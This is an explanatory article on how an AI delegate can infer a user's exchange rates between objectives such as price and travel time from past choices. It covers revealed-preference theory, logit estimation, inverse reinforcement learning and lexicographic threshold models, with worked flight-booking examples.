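# Learning a user's priorities from their choices, for AI systems that decide on the user's behalf

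## The problem of choosing for someone else

When people let someone else decide for them, the decision usually involves a trade-off. For example, the cheaper flight takes longer, or the more convenient hotel costs more. An AI system that books, buys or schedules on a person's behalf has to settle such trade-offs as that person would, so it needs to estimate how much the person cares about each factor. One way to do this is to infer it from the person's earlier choices.

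The person for whom the system decides is the *principal*, and the system is the *delegate*. Suppose that the principal is a traveller and the delegate is software that books the traveller's flights. The traveller cares about the price of the ticket and the length of the journey; each of these is an *objective*. The flights on offer for one trip form a *menu*. The delegate has a record of two bookings that the traveller made in person:

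- The traveller took a $550 flight of 8 hours over a $400 flight of 12 hours. They paid $150 to save four hours, so an hour is worth at least $37.50 to them.
- On another trip they took a $400 flight of 10 hours over a $520 flight of 8 hours. They declined to pay $120 to save two hours, so an hour is worth at most $60.

This arithmetic assumes a simple model of what the traveller wants, in which the value of a flight is −(*a* × price) − (*b* × hours). The numbers *a* and *b* are *weights*, meaning how much one unit of each objective counts in the principal's overall valuation. Choosing the $550, 8-hour flight over the $400, 12-hour one implies that 550*a* + 8*b* is no larger than 400*a* + 12*b*, so *b*/*a* is at least 37.5. By the same reasoning, the other booking implies that *b*/*a* is at most 60. The ratio *b*/*a* is the *exchange rate* between the two objectives, here the number of dollars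 the traveller would give up to save an hour. The delegate cannot learn *a* and *b* separately from such choices, but it does not need to, because doubling both would not change any booking.

The interval from $37.50 to $60 is reliable only if several assumptions hold. The flights on each menu must have differed in nothing else the traveller cared about. An hour must be worth the same on both trips, although people's priorities often depend on the situation. The ninth hour in the air must be as unwelcome as the twelfth. The traveller must also have always picked the flight they preferred. Statistical methods such as the logit model relax this last assumption by making the better option more likely to be chosen, but not certain.

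### Best option, ranking and exchange rate

A delegate might try to learn which option is best for the user, which objective the user ranks higher, or how much of one objective the user would give up for more of another. These are easy to confuse, and a delegate that has learned one may still not know the others.

Knowing the best option is enough to make one booking. If the delegate knows that the traveller prefers the $550 flight to the $400 one, it can book the $550 flight whenever it sees the same two again. But airlines change their prices from day to day, so this will rarely happen.

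A ranking of objectives is not enough for a delegate to choose the right flight, because the choice depends on how much time a flight saves and how much more it costs. A traveller might well tell an assistant that "time matters more than money" (a preference that someone reports in words, or on a scale, is a *stated preference*). A delegate that took this at face value would have booked the $520 flight on the later trip, which the traveller turned down. If it had been told that money matters more than time, it would have booked the 12-hour flight on the earlier trip, which the traveller also turned down. The traveller did not change their mind between the trips. A constant rate of $50 an hour accounts for both bookings. The four hours saved on the earlier trip were worth $200, more than the $150 they cost, but the two hours available on the later trip were worth only $100, less than the $120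 they would have cost.

The relative size of the weights also depends on the units. If the traveller values time at $50 an hour, the weight on an hour is fifty times the weight on a dollar, so time seems to matter far more than money. If the journey is measured in minutes, the weight on a minute is only about 0.83 times the weight on a dollar, so money seems to matter more, even though nothing about the traveller has changed. Comparing two weights is meaningless until the units are fixed, and people don't specify units in everyday talk about priorities.

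A ranking settles every case if the principal means it strictly, so that any saving of time, however small, justifies any price. Our traveller's two bookings rule out both this ranking and its reverse. A ranking is also useful when it includes amounts. If the traveller says "I would rather lose $100 than two hours", the delegate can infer that an hour is worth at least $50 to them. Combined with the bookings, this would narrow the interval to between $50 and $60. But the traveller has then compared two specific losses, which puts a bound on an exchange rate rather than ranking the objectives themselves.

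### Revealed preference, from Samuelson to Afriat

A *revealed preference* is a preference that an observer infers from what someone chose. The idea goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson's paper *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938). By then, economists had largely stopped treating utility as a quantity of satisfaction in the mind, and worked instead with the rates at which a consumer would swap one good for another. Samuelson argued that the objection to utility also applied to these exchange rates, which are ratios of marginal utilities. If economists do not claim to know by introspection how utility behaves, many people will deny that they can know how these ratios behave either. His doubt therefore applies to the exchange rates that a delegate needs to know. According to the online economics library Econlib, his practical aim was to tell from a consumer's choices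 whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off.

Someone who chooses one thing when they could have had another reveals a preference for the thing they chose. Samuelson added a consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference. If someone's choices reveal a preference for *x* over *y* on one occasion, they should not reveal a preference for *y* over *x* on another. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, describe this as the simplest test of whether a person is maximising anything. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition from direct reversals to longer loops, such as preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Both men assumed that the observer knows the consumer's entire demand function, meaning what the consumer would buy at every combination of prices and income, but nobody has such data about a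 real person. In 1967 Sydney Afriat asked what one can conclude from a finite list of purchases, which is all that a delegate will ever have.

Houthakker's extension detects inconsistent loops of choices, such as a loop of three. Suppose a different traveller is offered three flights in pairs: Fast ($550, 8 hours), Middle ($470, 10 hours) and Cheap ($400, 12 hours). They choose Fast over Cheap, Cheap over Middle, and Middle over Fast. No pair came up twice, so there is no direct reversal, and any two of the choices are consistent with each other. But no valuation fits all three, because it would have to put Fast above Cheap, Cheap above Middle and Middle above Fast, which would make Fast worth more than itself.

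A person with one stable valuation never produces such a loop. Afriat proved the converse. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) present the theorem in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, if a finite set of purchases contains no such loop, some valuation on which more is better fits them. The reason is easy to see for a short list of options. If we draw an arrow from each option the person took to each one they passed up for it, and the arrows never form a circle, we can line up the options so that every arrow points down the line. Any numbers that decrease along the line are then a valuation that fits. Afriat's own setting, with bundles of goods and prices, needs more work, but a computer can still check the condition with ordinary linear programming.

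A person who does not care which flight they get might choose in any pattern. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that a constant valuation, one that gives every option the same number, fits every possible record, so the theorem can rule out a record only if at least some of the comparisons are strict. With purchases, the strictness comes from the budget. If a shopper passed up a bundle that cost less than the one they bought, they could have had that bundle and a little more of something else, so they must strictly prefer the one they bought. This argument does not carry over to flights, because a traveller cannot buy a little more of a flight. The survey covers a later version of the theorem for arbitrary menus, due to Nishimura, Ok and Quah, in which strictness comes from comparisons the observer assumes, such as that a cheaper flight of the same length is better.

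In the example of the three flights, suppose that Fast had dropped from $550 to $540 by the time the traveller chose Middle over it. Middle is then at least as good as Fast at $540, which is strictly better than Fast at $550, which is at least as good as Cheap, which is at least as good as Middle. This would make Middle strictly better than itself, so indifference between the flights can no longer explain the choices.

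The valuation that the theorem guarantees need not be a pair of weights. Without the last of the three choices, the traveller has only taken Fast over Cheap and Cheap over Middle. There is no loop, and the order Fast, Cheap, Middle fits. That order may even make sense, if 8 hours gets the traveller home for dinner and 10 hours does not. But no constant exchange rate between money and time fits, because paying $150 to save four hours values an hour at $37.50 or more, and refusing to pay $70 to save two values it at $35 or less. A delegate that models its principal with weights is therefore assuming more than consistency, and the weights can misdescribe a person whose record passes Afriat's test.

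More than one valuation can also fit the same choices. The original traveller's two bookings contain no loop, and every rate between $37.50 and $60 fits them equally well, as do some valuations without a constant rate.

### What delegation adds

Someone who chooses on another person's behalf has to pick from a set of options that the person has never seen. That takes more than checking whether the person's past choices are consistent, which is where an economist testing a consumer's purchases can stop.

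The number of possible menus alone makes this unavoidable. *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* (Suleymanov, 2026) defines menus as the non-empty subsets of a finite set of alternatives, so ten flights make 1,013 different menus of two or more. The options also change. The original traveller's record contains four flights. The traveller took the $400, 10-hour flight over the $520, 8-hour one, and the $550, 8-hour flight over the $400, 12-hour one. The $520 flight is better than the $550 one because it is cheaper and takes the same time. The delegate can therefore rank all four without estimating any weight. But if a fifth flight appears at $450 and 9 hours, the delegate cannot tell from this ranking where it belongs, because it is either cheaper but slower or faster but more expensive than each of the four.

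The exchange rate lets the delegate settle most of the comparisons. The new flight costs $50 more than the 12-hour one and saves three hours. That is about $17 an hour, well below $37.50, so the traveller would prefer the new flight. The 8-hour flights cost $70 and $100 more than the new one and save only one hour. Both work out to more than $60 an hour, so the traveller would not want them. The delegate still can't decide between the new flight and the $400, 10-hour one, because the hour saved costs $50, which is between $37.50 and $60. Extending the record in this way also assumes a constant rate, which two bookings are far too few to test.

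How much the uncertainty about the traveller's weights matters depends on the stakes. If their true rate is $37.50 an hour, booking the new flight leaves them $12.50 worse off. If it is $60, not booking it leaves them $10 worse off. When two flights on a long journey differ by ten hours and $500, the break-even rate is still $50 an hour, but the wrong booking can leave the traveller up to $125 worse off.

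Such errors did less harm when software only gave advice. Suleymanov contrasts recommender systems, which filter and rank options but leave the selection to the user, with recent agents that also make the final choice. A traveller who sees a badly sorted list of flights scrolls down and picks the right one, which also adds a new choice to the record. When an agent books the flight, nobody corrects the error before the money is spent, and the record gains the agent's choice instead of the traveller's.

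The worst errors can come from a preference the agent doesn't know about, rather than from a slightly wrong rate. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, imagine a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and may end up with a nonrefundable ticket and an extremely long layover. They see such cases as a new form of the principal-agent problem, the old economic question of how to get someone to act in another's interest. The usual worry is that the agent has interests of its own, but in this example it may have none, and the problem is that the traveller has not said everything they want. A record of past choices can help, because a traveller who always avoids long layovers leaves evidence of that preference without having to mention it. But the agent can use that evidence only if the record includes the layovers. If the record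 contains only prices and total hours, the agent would attribute the traveller's dislike of long layovers to the value they place on time, and could then pay too much for a fast flight on a route with no layover.

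## Estimating exchange rates from repeated choices

The interval from $37.50 to $60 an hour holds only if the traveller always picks the flight they prefer, and real people are less consistent. Tomlinson and Benson (2020) note in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* that people often order different dishes from the same menu on two visits. A longer record of the traveller's bookings would probably contain a contradiction. They might pay $130 to save two hours one month, which values an hour at $65 or more, and refuse to pay $120 to save two hours the next, which values it at $60 or less. No single rate fits both choices, even if the traveller's priorities have stayed the same. The usual solution is to calculate how probable the record would be at each possible rate, instead of using it to rule rates out.

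### From values to probabilities

The delegate values each flight by the same weighted sum of price and hours as before. If it measures value in dollars, the weight on price is 1 and the weight on an hour is the exchange rate *r*:

value of a flight = −price − *r* × hours

In the first pair from the traveller's record, the faster flight costs $150 more and saves four hours. If the traveller values time at $50 an hour, the faster flight is worth 4 × 50 − 150 = $50 more to them than the slower one, after accounting for the higher fare.

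The logit model then turns this difference into a probability. If the faster flight is worth *d* dollars more than the slower one, the traveller takes it with probability

P(faster) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β* × *d*))

The number *β*, the *choice consistency*, measures how reliably the traveller picks the option they value more. If *β* is zero, they choose at random. If it is very large, they almost always take the better flight. With *β* = 0.02 per dollar, each additional $50 of value multiplies the odds by *e*, about 2.72. The faster flight in the first pair is worth $50 more, so the odds in its favour are 2.72 to 1 and its probability is 0.73. On a menu with more than two flights, the probability of each one is exp(*β* × its value), divided by the sum of the same expression over all flights on the menu.

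*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) traces this rule to the psychologists Duncan Luce (1959) and Roger Shepard (1957). In 1973, the economist Daniel McFadden made it a standard tool for estimating weights from data. In his version, a person's value for an option is the weighted sum plus a random term, and the person takes the option with the highest total. If the random terms are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the logit formula gives the exact choice probabilities.

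The random term can stand for several things. Tomlinson and Benson mention real fluctuations in preferences and imperfect access to one's own desires. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) says instead that drivers take the route that is best for them, and that their choices look random because the data omit some of what they care about. The same formula can describe all of these cases, but the right booking depends on which one applies. If the traveller sometimes misreads a price, the delegate should book the higher-valued flight every time. If they sometimes take the slower flight because it leaves from a nearer airport, the delegate would be wrong to book the faster one on those days.

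### Fitting the weights

For any values of *r* and *β*, the delegate can calculate how probable each of the traveller's choices was. The product of these probabilities is the *likelihood*. The traveller took the faster flight in the first pair and the slower flight in the second, where the faster one cost $120 more and saved two hours. With *r* = $50 and *β* = 0.02, these choices have probabilities 0.73 and 0.60, so the likelihood is 0.44. With *r* = $42.50 and *β* = 0.05, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.85 and the likelihood is 0.62, so these values fit the two bookings better.

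Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the values that make the likelihood as large as possible. This is computationally easy for the logit model if the delegate works with the weights on a dollar and on an hour in the formula for the probabilities, which are *a* = *β* and *b* = *β* × *r*. The logarithm of the likelihood is then a concave function of the weights, as Tomlinson and Benson show for a more general model. It has no lower peaks where a search could get stuck, so a computer that keeps moving uphill will approach the highest point if there is one.

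With only two bookings, the likelihood has no peak. At any rate between $37.50 and $60 an hour, the traveller chose the flight they valued more both times, so raising the consistency parameter *β* always makes the record more probable. At $45 an hour and a consistency of 0.2 per dollar, the likelihood is above 0.99. The fitted model would describe a traveller who never makes a mistake, and the rate could still be anywhere between $37.50 and $60. The likelihood has a peak only when the record contains choices that no single rate can explain, so some inconsistency helps the estimate.

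Suppose instead that each pair came up 100 times, and the traveller took the faster flight 73 times from the first pair and 40 times from the second. The best-fitting values are $49.89 an hour and 0.0201 per dollar. The standard error of the rate is about $3, so the 95% interval would be roughly $44 to $56 even after 200 bookings, and few people book that many flights between the same kinds of options.

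A delegate with less data can calculate a *posterior*, the probabilities it assigns to the possible weights after seeing the choices. It starts with a probability for each weight, multiplies it by that weight's likelihood, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the delegate considers only the rates $30, $50 and $70 an hour, thinks them equally probable at first, and assumes a consistency of 0.02. After the two bookings, their probabilities are about 25%, 40% and 34%. If it believes the traveller chooses more carefully and assumes a consistency of 0.05, the same bookings move the probabilities further, to 16%, 60% and 24%.

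### Confusing consistency with the weights

A traveller who takes the faster flight 73% of the time may have a slight preference for it and choose carefully, or a strong preference and choose carelessly. Knox and colleagues point out that scaling up all the traveller's values has the same effect on the choice probabilities as making the traveller more consistent. The probabilities depend only on the product of the values and the consistency.

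Fixing the value of a dollar at 1 removes part of this ambiguity, but a change in the exchange rate can still be offset by a change in the consistency. In the first pair, the probability is 0.73 whenever *β* × (4*r* − 150) = 1. This holds if an hour is worth $40 and the consistency is 0.1, and also for $42.50 and 0.05, $50 and 0.02, or $100 and 0.004. If the traveller faced this pair a thousand times, the delegate would learn the probability precisely, but it would learn only that an hour is worth more than $37.50.

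The second pair separates the two explanations:

| Menu | Hour worth | Extra value of the faster flight | Consistency per dollar | Probability of taking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair: $150 more, 4 hours saved | $50.00 | $50 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| First pair: $150 more, 4 hours saved | $42.50 | $20 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Second pair: $120 more, 2 hours saved | $50.00 | −$20 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Second pair: $120 more, 2 hours saved | $42.50 | −$35 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

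A delegate can solve for the weights from the two frequencies. The logarithm of the odds is 1 in the first pair, so 4*b* − 150*a* = 1. If the traveller takes the faster flight from the second pair 40% of the time, the logarithm of the odds there is about −0.4, so 2*b* − 120*a* = −0.4. The only solution is *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 1, which gives a rate of *b*/*a* = $50 an hour.

A delegate that confuses consistency with the weights can book the wrong flight. Suppose it has seen only the first pair and assumes a consistency of 0.05 when the true figure is 0.02. It will infer that an hour is worth $42.50 to the traveller instead of $50. If the traveller could then save one hour for $46, the delegate would book the slower flight, although the faster one is worth $4 more to them after the extra fare.

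The same confusion can arise when comparing people. The traveller with the rate of $50 has a weight of 1 on an hour, and the one with the rate of $42.50 has a weight of 0.05 × 42.50 = 2.125. The second traveller would pay less for an hour but has a larger weight because their choices are more consistent. Someone who compared only the weights would wrongly conclude that the second traveller cares more than twice as much about time. Dividing by the weight on price removes the effect of consistency and leaves the exchange rate.

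### Menus that leave the exchange rate open

A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. In the logit model, unlimited choices from one pair of options give one equation in the weights, as in the calculation above. Finding two unknown weights therefore requires two equations that are not multiples of each other. More generally, the differences between the options must vary independently across all the objectives. Tomlinson and Benson prove a condition of this kind for their model and report that real datasets usually satisfy it if no recorded feature is redundant.

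A new pair of flights does not always give a new equation. Suppose the traveller can pay $75 to save two hours. The prices and times differ from those in the first pair, but the break-even rate is again $37.50 an hour. Both explanations in the table predict that the traveller would take this faster flight with probability 0.62, so choices from the new pair do not help distinguish them. A single menu of three flights can be enough, however. If the options are $550 for 8 hours, $470 for 10 and $400 for 12, the first two hours saved cost $35 each and the next two cost $40 each, so the proportions in which the traveller chooses the three flights give two independent equations.

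When one flight is both cheaper and faster than the other, a traveller who values money and time will prefer it at any exchange rate, so even twenty such bookings would not narrow down the rate. These choices do provide information about the traveller's consistency. If one flight is $50 cheaper and an hour shorter, a traveller with a rate of $50 an hour and a consistency of 0.02 takes it with probability 0.88, and one with a rate of $42.50 an hour and a consistency of 0.05 takes it with probability 0.99. How often the traveller picks the worse flight could therefore help the delegate choose between explanations that fit the first pair equally well. But this works only if the traveller is as careful with easy choices as with difficult ones. A traveller who often picks the slower and more expensive flight may also have a reason that the delegate has not recorded, such as a preferred airline.

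The delegate also cannot tell how much each of two objectives matters if they always change together. Suppose the traveller cares about the number of connections as well as price and time, and on every route in the record each connection adds exactly two hours. The bookings might show that the traveller would pay $100 to avoid a connection and the two hours it adds. Saving an hour could then be worth $50 and avoiding the connection itself nothing, or saving an hour could be worth $30 and avoiding the connection $40. More bookings on the same routes will not show which is correct.

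The difference matters when the pattern changes. Suppose two flights on a new route each have one connection, and the faster one costs $150 more and saves four hours. The time saved is worth $200 under the first explanation and $120 under the second, so the delegate should book the faster flight if the first is right and the slower one if the second is. If the two objectives almost always move together, the weights are identifiable in principle, but the estimate depends on the few bookings where they didn't.

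To represent the traveller who wants to be home for dinner, the delegate can add an objective to the weighted sum that is 1 if the flight arrives in time and 0 otherwise, and estimate its weight. Estimating each added weight requires menus in which the new objective varies independently of the others. But a weighted sum with finite weights cannot represent a principal who refuses to trade one objective for another at all.

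### From single choices to sequences of actions

Many decisions come in sequences, where one step affects which options are available later. To interpret a step correctly, the delegate has to consider what it made possible. Suppose a traveller books a journey one leg at a time and pays $100 more for a first leg that arrives half an hour earlier. A delegate that looks only at this leg will infer that an hour is worth at least $200 to the traveller. But if the earlier arrival lets the traveller catch a connection that gets them home three hours sooner, they have paid only about $33 for each hour saved.

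*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring the goals that would explain a sequence of actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward for each step and looks for behaviour that maximises reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave an early formal treatment of the inverse problem in 2000. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of what happens next. The learner knows all of this but not the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of objectives, the task is to find the weights.

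Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* that inferring a reward from behaviour has no unique answer, because many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Even a reward of zero for everything explains any behaviour, just as a constant valuation fits every record in Afriat's theorem.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a probabilistic solution. Suppose that a driver can take many routes from home to the airport. For each route ξ, let *f*(ξ) be the list of its totals on each objective, such as minutes and tolls, and let *w* be the list of weights. If each action has one certain outcome, the model assigns the route the probability

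P(ξ | *w*) = exp(*w* · *f*(ξ)) / *Z*(*w*)

Here *w* · *f*(ξ) is the weighted sum of the totals, and *Z*(*w*) is the sum of exp(*w* · *f*) over all possible routes. This is the logit formula with whole routes as the options. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* derives the maximum-entropy method as a special case of a model in which each driver chooses the route with the highest reward for them, and those rewards are only partly observed.

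The name comes from the principle used to derive the formula. Many probability distributions over routes would match the driver's average travel time and average toll. The method chooses the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most random one. The method also rules out the zero reward in most cases, because setting all the weights to zero makes every route equally probable, which poorly describes a driver who nearly always takes one of the same two roads.

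To fit the weights, the learner compares the average totals on the observed routes with those the model predicts. If the driver's trips average 34 minutes and the model's average 38, the learner increases the penalty per minute and recalculates the predictions. It adjusts every weight this way until the averages match. The main difficulty is the number of possible routes. Twenty junctions with two exits each can produce more than a million, so practical algorithms compute the sum over routes step by step instead of listing them all.

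This approach has been applied to real behaviour from the beginning. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues trained a model of route preferences on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers. Such data are much richer than a traveller's bookings, because a single trip involves dozens of turns, and at each one the driver chooses one road over others.

A delegate will sometimes see, or ask about, only part of a sequence. Most methods that learn from comparisons between such fragments apply the logit model to each fragment's total reward. Knox and colleagues argue that this ignores where a fragment ends. They compare a car that is heading for a brick wall but has not yet lost any reward with a car that scrapes the wall while escaping a crash. The first fragment has the higher total, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

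Their alternative applies the logit model to *regret*, which is how far a fragment falls short of the best the person could have done from its starting point. For the traveller's first leg, this would include the value of catching the earlier connection. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons generated by regret identify a reward with the same optimal behaviour as the true one, while comparisons based on summed rewards can fail to. They also collected preferences from people in a grid-based task, and regret predicted these better than summed rewards did. The approach assumes that people can recognise the best course of action when they see it, which is less plausible in unfamiliar situations.

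### Weights in multi-objective reinforcement learning

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, a software agent receives a separate reward for each objective, and a set of weights determines how it trades them off. An obvious way to recover these weights from demonstrated behaviour is to guess them, train an agent with the guess, compare its behaviour with the demonstrations, and try again. This is slow because every guess requires training a new agent.

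Lu, Mannion and Mason (2024), in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the repeated training. They train one agent that can act on any weights, then run it with many different weights and record the total reward it earns on each objective. Next, they train a neural network to predict the weights from these totals. The network can estimate the weights behind a new demonstration in a single calculation, and the demonstrator doesn't have to answer any questions.

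To make the method tolerate mistakes, they generate half of the demonstrations with an agent that sometimes takes its second- or third-best action. They tested it in three simulated environments:

- In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine chooses among ten treasures and loses a point for every step it takes.
- In Traffic, an agent collects two items while trading off time against road rules, collisions and hitting walls. Under the weights for "always safe" behaviour, avoiding one collision is worth 50 steps, and under those for "always fast" it is worth only one.
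- In Item Gathering, an agent collects coloured items alongside another agent, and may place a positive or a negative weight on the other's success.

In Deep Sea Treasure, the method inferred the weights correctly in every case, and Lu and colleagues report that its accuracy was 20% and 42% higher than that of two older methods. In Traffic, they measured error as the difference between the rewards earned with the inferred weights and with the true weights, and the method's error was 95% and 98% lower than the older methods'. In Item Gathering, its error was about 75% lower than that of either older method. The method was also faster, even including training. It took 95% and 88% less time than the older methods in Deep Sea Treasure, and 82% and 50% less in Item Gathering.

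Deep Sea Treasure has only ten treasures, so a range of weights leads the submarine to the same one. Lu and colleagues count any estimate in the right range as correct, so a perfect score does not mean that the network recovered the exact weights. This standard is sensible for a delegate that will face the same options again. The difference between $45 and $55 an hour is irrelevant if no pair of flights has a break-even rate between them, but a new pair may have one.

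The experiment was also easier than learning from a person. The demonstrators were simulated agents with fixed weights, and the same rule generated their mistakes in the training data and the test. Each estimate used the average of 100 demonstrations. The results show that the method can infer the weights of agents like those it was trained on from their behaviour, but not how well it would work on a few dozen choices by someone who makes different kinds of mistakes.

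More recent work relaxes some of these assumptions. A record may contain the choices of several people, such as a family sharing one account. Shah and colleagues simulated 20 paths across a small grid, ten by a traveller who liked grass and ten by one who liked rocks, and removed the labels. Their algorithm alternates between estimating which traveller produced each path and refitting each traveller's weights. It recovered both travellers' main preferences, but the evidence for two travellers instead of one was slight. In a comparison over 50 simulated datasets, the average log-likelihood per path was −203.699 with two sets of weights and −203.732 with one. Over 20 paths, this difference makes the record only about twice as probable under the model with two sets, even though that model has more weights to fit. Whoever runs the algorithm also has to tell it how many types of traveller to look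 for.

The same algorithm also infers which places the travellers are forbidden to enter, and it wrongly marked as forbidden some ordinary tiles that nobody had visited. A booking delegate could make a similar mistake by concluding that a principal refuses to fly with an airline they have never needed.

In *Learning What Matters Now*, the weights change with the circumstances, and the agent keeps a probabilistic belief about them that it updates from recent interaction. It learns from the rewards it receives on each objective, so the method does not directly show how to learn the weights from a person's choices.

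All these methods assume that the objectives are known and only their weights are missing. This is reasonable for price and travel time, which appear on every booking, but less so for comfort. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the reverse problem, taking the weights of several teachers as given and learning the objectives from the teachers' comparisons. They note that one comparison constrains only one weighted combination of the objectives. If every question uses the same weights, the data cannot show how each objective contributes to the total, so they vary the weights slightly from question to question. A human teacher would then have to say which flight they would choose if they cared a little more about comfort than they do, which may be hard.

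Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, question whether people always combine their objectives into one value. They let a person answer that two options are incomparable, which is different from being indifferent between them, and in their model this answer becomes more likely as the conflict between the objectives grows. Unlike the logit model, theirs distinguishes a traveller who cannot decide between saving $1,000 and saving 20 hours from one who cannot decide between two identical flights.

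The distinction makes fitting harder. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that meets their requirements has the shape that guarantees a search for the best fit will not get stuck. The information they gain also differs from an exchange rate. Their requirements make a clear preference the typical answer when one option is much better on every objective, but such a choice does not reveal the exchange rate. A booking record would not contain the answer "incomparable", because a traveller who has to get somewhere will eventually choose a flight, so the delegate would learn of the conflict only by asking.

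## Strict priorities and thresholds

A delegate that adds up weighted scores will never choose some options, whatever weights it uses. Suppose a traveller rates hotels from 0 to 1 on quiet and on location. One hotel is silent but remote and scores (1, 0), another is central but noisy and scores (0, 1), and a third scores (0.4, 0.4). With a weight of *a* on quiet and *b* on location, the hotels are worth *a*, *b* and 0.4 × (*a* + *b*). If the traveller likes both quiet and a good location, both weights are positive. The larger weight is at least half of their sum, so one of the extreme hotels always beats the balanced one. Under the logit model, the traveller sometimes picks the balanced hotel, but with a probability of at most one third, so no pair of weights fits a traveller who books it nine times out of ten.

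A traveller who cannot sleep in the noisy hotel and cannot get to meetings from the remote one has good reason to prefer the balanced hotel. This traveller might value each hotel by the lower of its two scores, which puts the balanced hotel at 0.4 and the others at 0. Adding the square roots of the scores has a similar effect, because the extreme hotels are then worth 1 and the balanced one about 1.26. A single valuation can therefore describe this traveller, as long as it is not a plain weighted sum. But the delegate then has to learn how each objective's value changes with its score, as well as the weights.

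### Strict rankings and thresholds

Other people refuse to trade one objective for another. A traveller might always take the flight with fewer connections and look at the price only when the connections are equal. This is called *lexicographic priority*. Kohli and Jedidi (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, compare it to the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

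Ordinary weights can reproduce such a ranking over a limited range. If flights have zero, one or two connections and cost between $200 and $1,400, any weight above $1,200 per connection works, because no fare difference can then make up for an extra connection. Kohli and Jedidi prove that, in general, the smallest step on each objective must count for more than the largest possible differences on all lower-ranked objectives combined. Within this range of fares, weights of $1,300 and $1 million produce the same bookings, so the delegate can learn only a lower limit on the exchange rate from the record. The $1,300 weight no longer works once a $2,000 fare appears, because fares can then differ by $1,800.

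No single valuation, whatever its shape, can represent a strict ranking if the higher-ranked objective varies continuously, as time does. Kohli and Jedidi trace this result back at least to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1954. Ranking time strictly above price would require a separate range of numbers for the prices at each possible journey time, and there are too many possible times for all these ranges to fit on the number line.

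A strict priority on time would also be a strange preference, because the traveller would pay thousands of dollars to land a second earlier. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a more plausible version, which Manzini and Mariotti (2012) describe in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*. The person chooses by the higher-ranked objective only if the options differ on it by more than a fixed threshold. Otherwise they ignore the difference and compare the options on the next objective.

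Thresholds can explain the loops of choices that no valuation fits. In the earlier loop, a traveller chose Fast ($550, 8 hours) over Cheap ($400, 12 hours), Cheap over Middle ($470, 10 hours), and Middle over Fast. All three choices follow from one rule, without any mistakes or changes of mind: take the faster flight if it saves more than three hours, and otherwise take the cheaper one. Fast saves four hours compared with Cheap, so the traveller takes Fast. The flights in each of the other two pairs differ by only two hours, so the traveller takes the cheaper one.

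Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, construct the same kind of loop from the points (−0.6, 2), (0, 0) and (0.6, −2), with a threshold of 1 on each objective. The point (−0.6, 2) beats (0, 0) because their difference of 0.6 on the first, higher-ranked objective is below the threshold, and (−0.6, 2) is 2 better on the second. For the same reason, (0, 0) beats (0.6, −2). But (0.6, −2) beats (−0.6, 2) because it is 1.2 better on the higher-ranked objective.

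Because the traveller's choices form a loop, the rule for pairs does not settle which flight they would want when all three are available. The delegate could first remove every flight more than three hours slower than the fastest, which eliminates Cheap, and then book Middle, the cheaper of the remaining two. Yet the traveller takes Cheap over Middle when those are the only options. The delegate therefore also needs to see what the traveller chooses from more than two options.

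### Learning ranked objectives with LORI

Hüyük and colleagues designed a method called LORI, short for Lexicographically-Ordered Reward Inference, to learn rankings with thresholds from choices between pairs. It allows for errors, so it does not need a record that fits any ranking perfectly. For each objective, the model gives a probability to three possible judgments: that option *x* is significantly better than option *y*, that it is significantly worse, or that the two are about equal. If *d* is the value of *x* minus the value of *y* on that objective, *ε* is the threshold and *β* is the consistency, then

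P(better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β* × (*d* − *ε*)))

P(worse) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β* × (−*d* − *ε*)))

P(equal) = 1 − P(better) − P(worse)

These are logit formulas, except that a difference has to exceed the threshold before "better" becomes more likely than not. Each objective has its own threshold and consistency. With the objectives numbered from the most important down, the probability that the person chooses *x* is

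P(*x* over *y*) = P(better on 1) + P(equal on 1) × P(better on 2) + P(equal on 1) × P(equal on 2) × P(better on 3) + …

Each term covers the case where the options are about equal on every higher-ranked objective and *x* is better on the next one. With a single objective and a threshold of zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary logit model.

Suppose the traveller who puts time first is choosing between Cheap and Middle. Their threshold on time is three hours, with a consistency of 2 per hour, and their threshold on price is $20, with a consistency of 0.05 per dollar. Cheap is two hours slower, so they judge it significantly slower with probability 0.12 and about equal on time with probability 0.88. It is also $70 cheaper, which they judge significant with probability 0.92. They therefore choose Cheap with probability 0.88 × 0.92, or about 0.81, and Middle with probability 0.13. In the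 remaining 6% of cases, the flights are about equal on both objectives and the model doesn't determine a choice. Hüyük and colleagues break such ties at random in their simulations.

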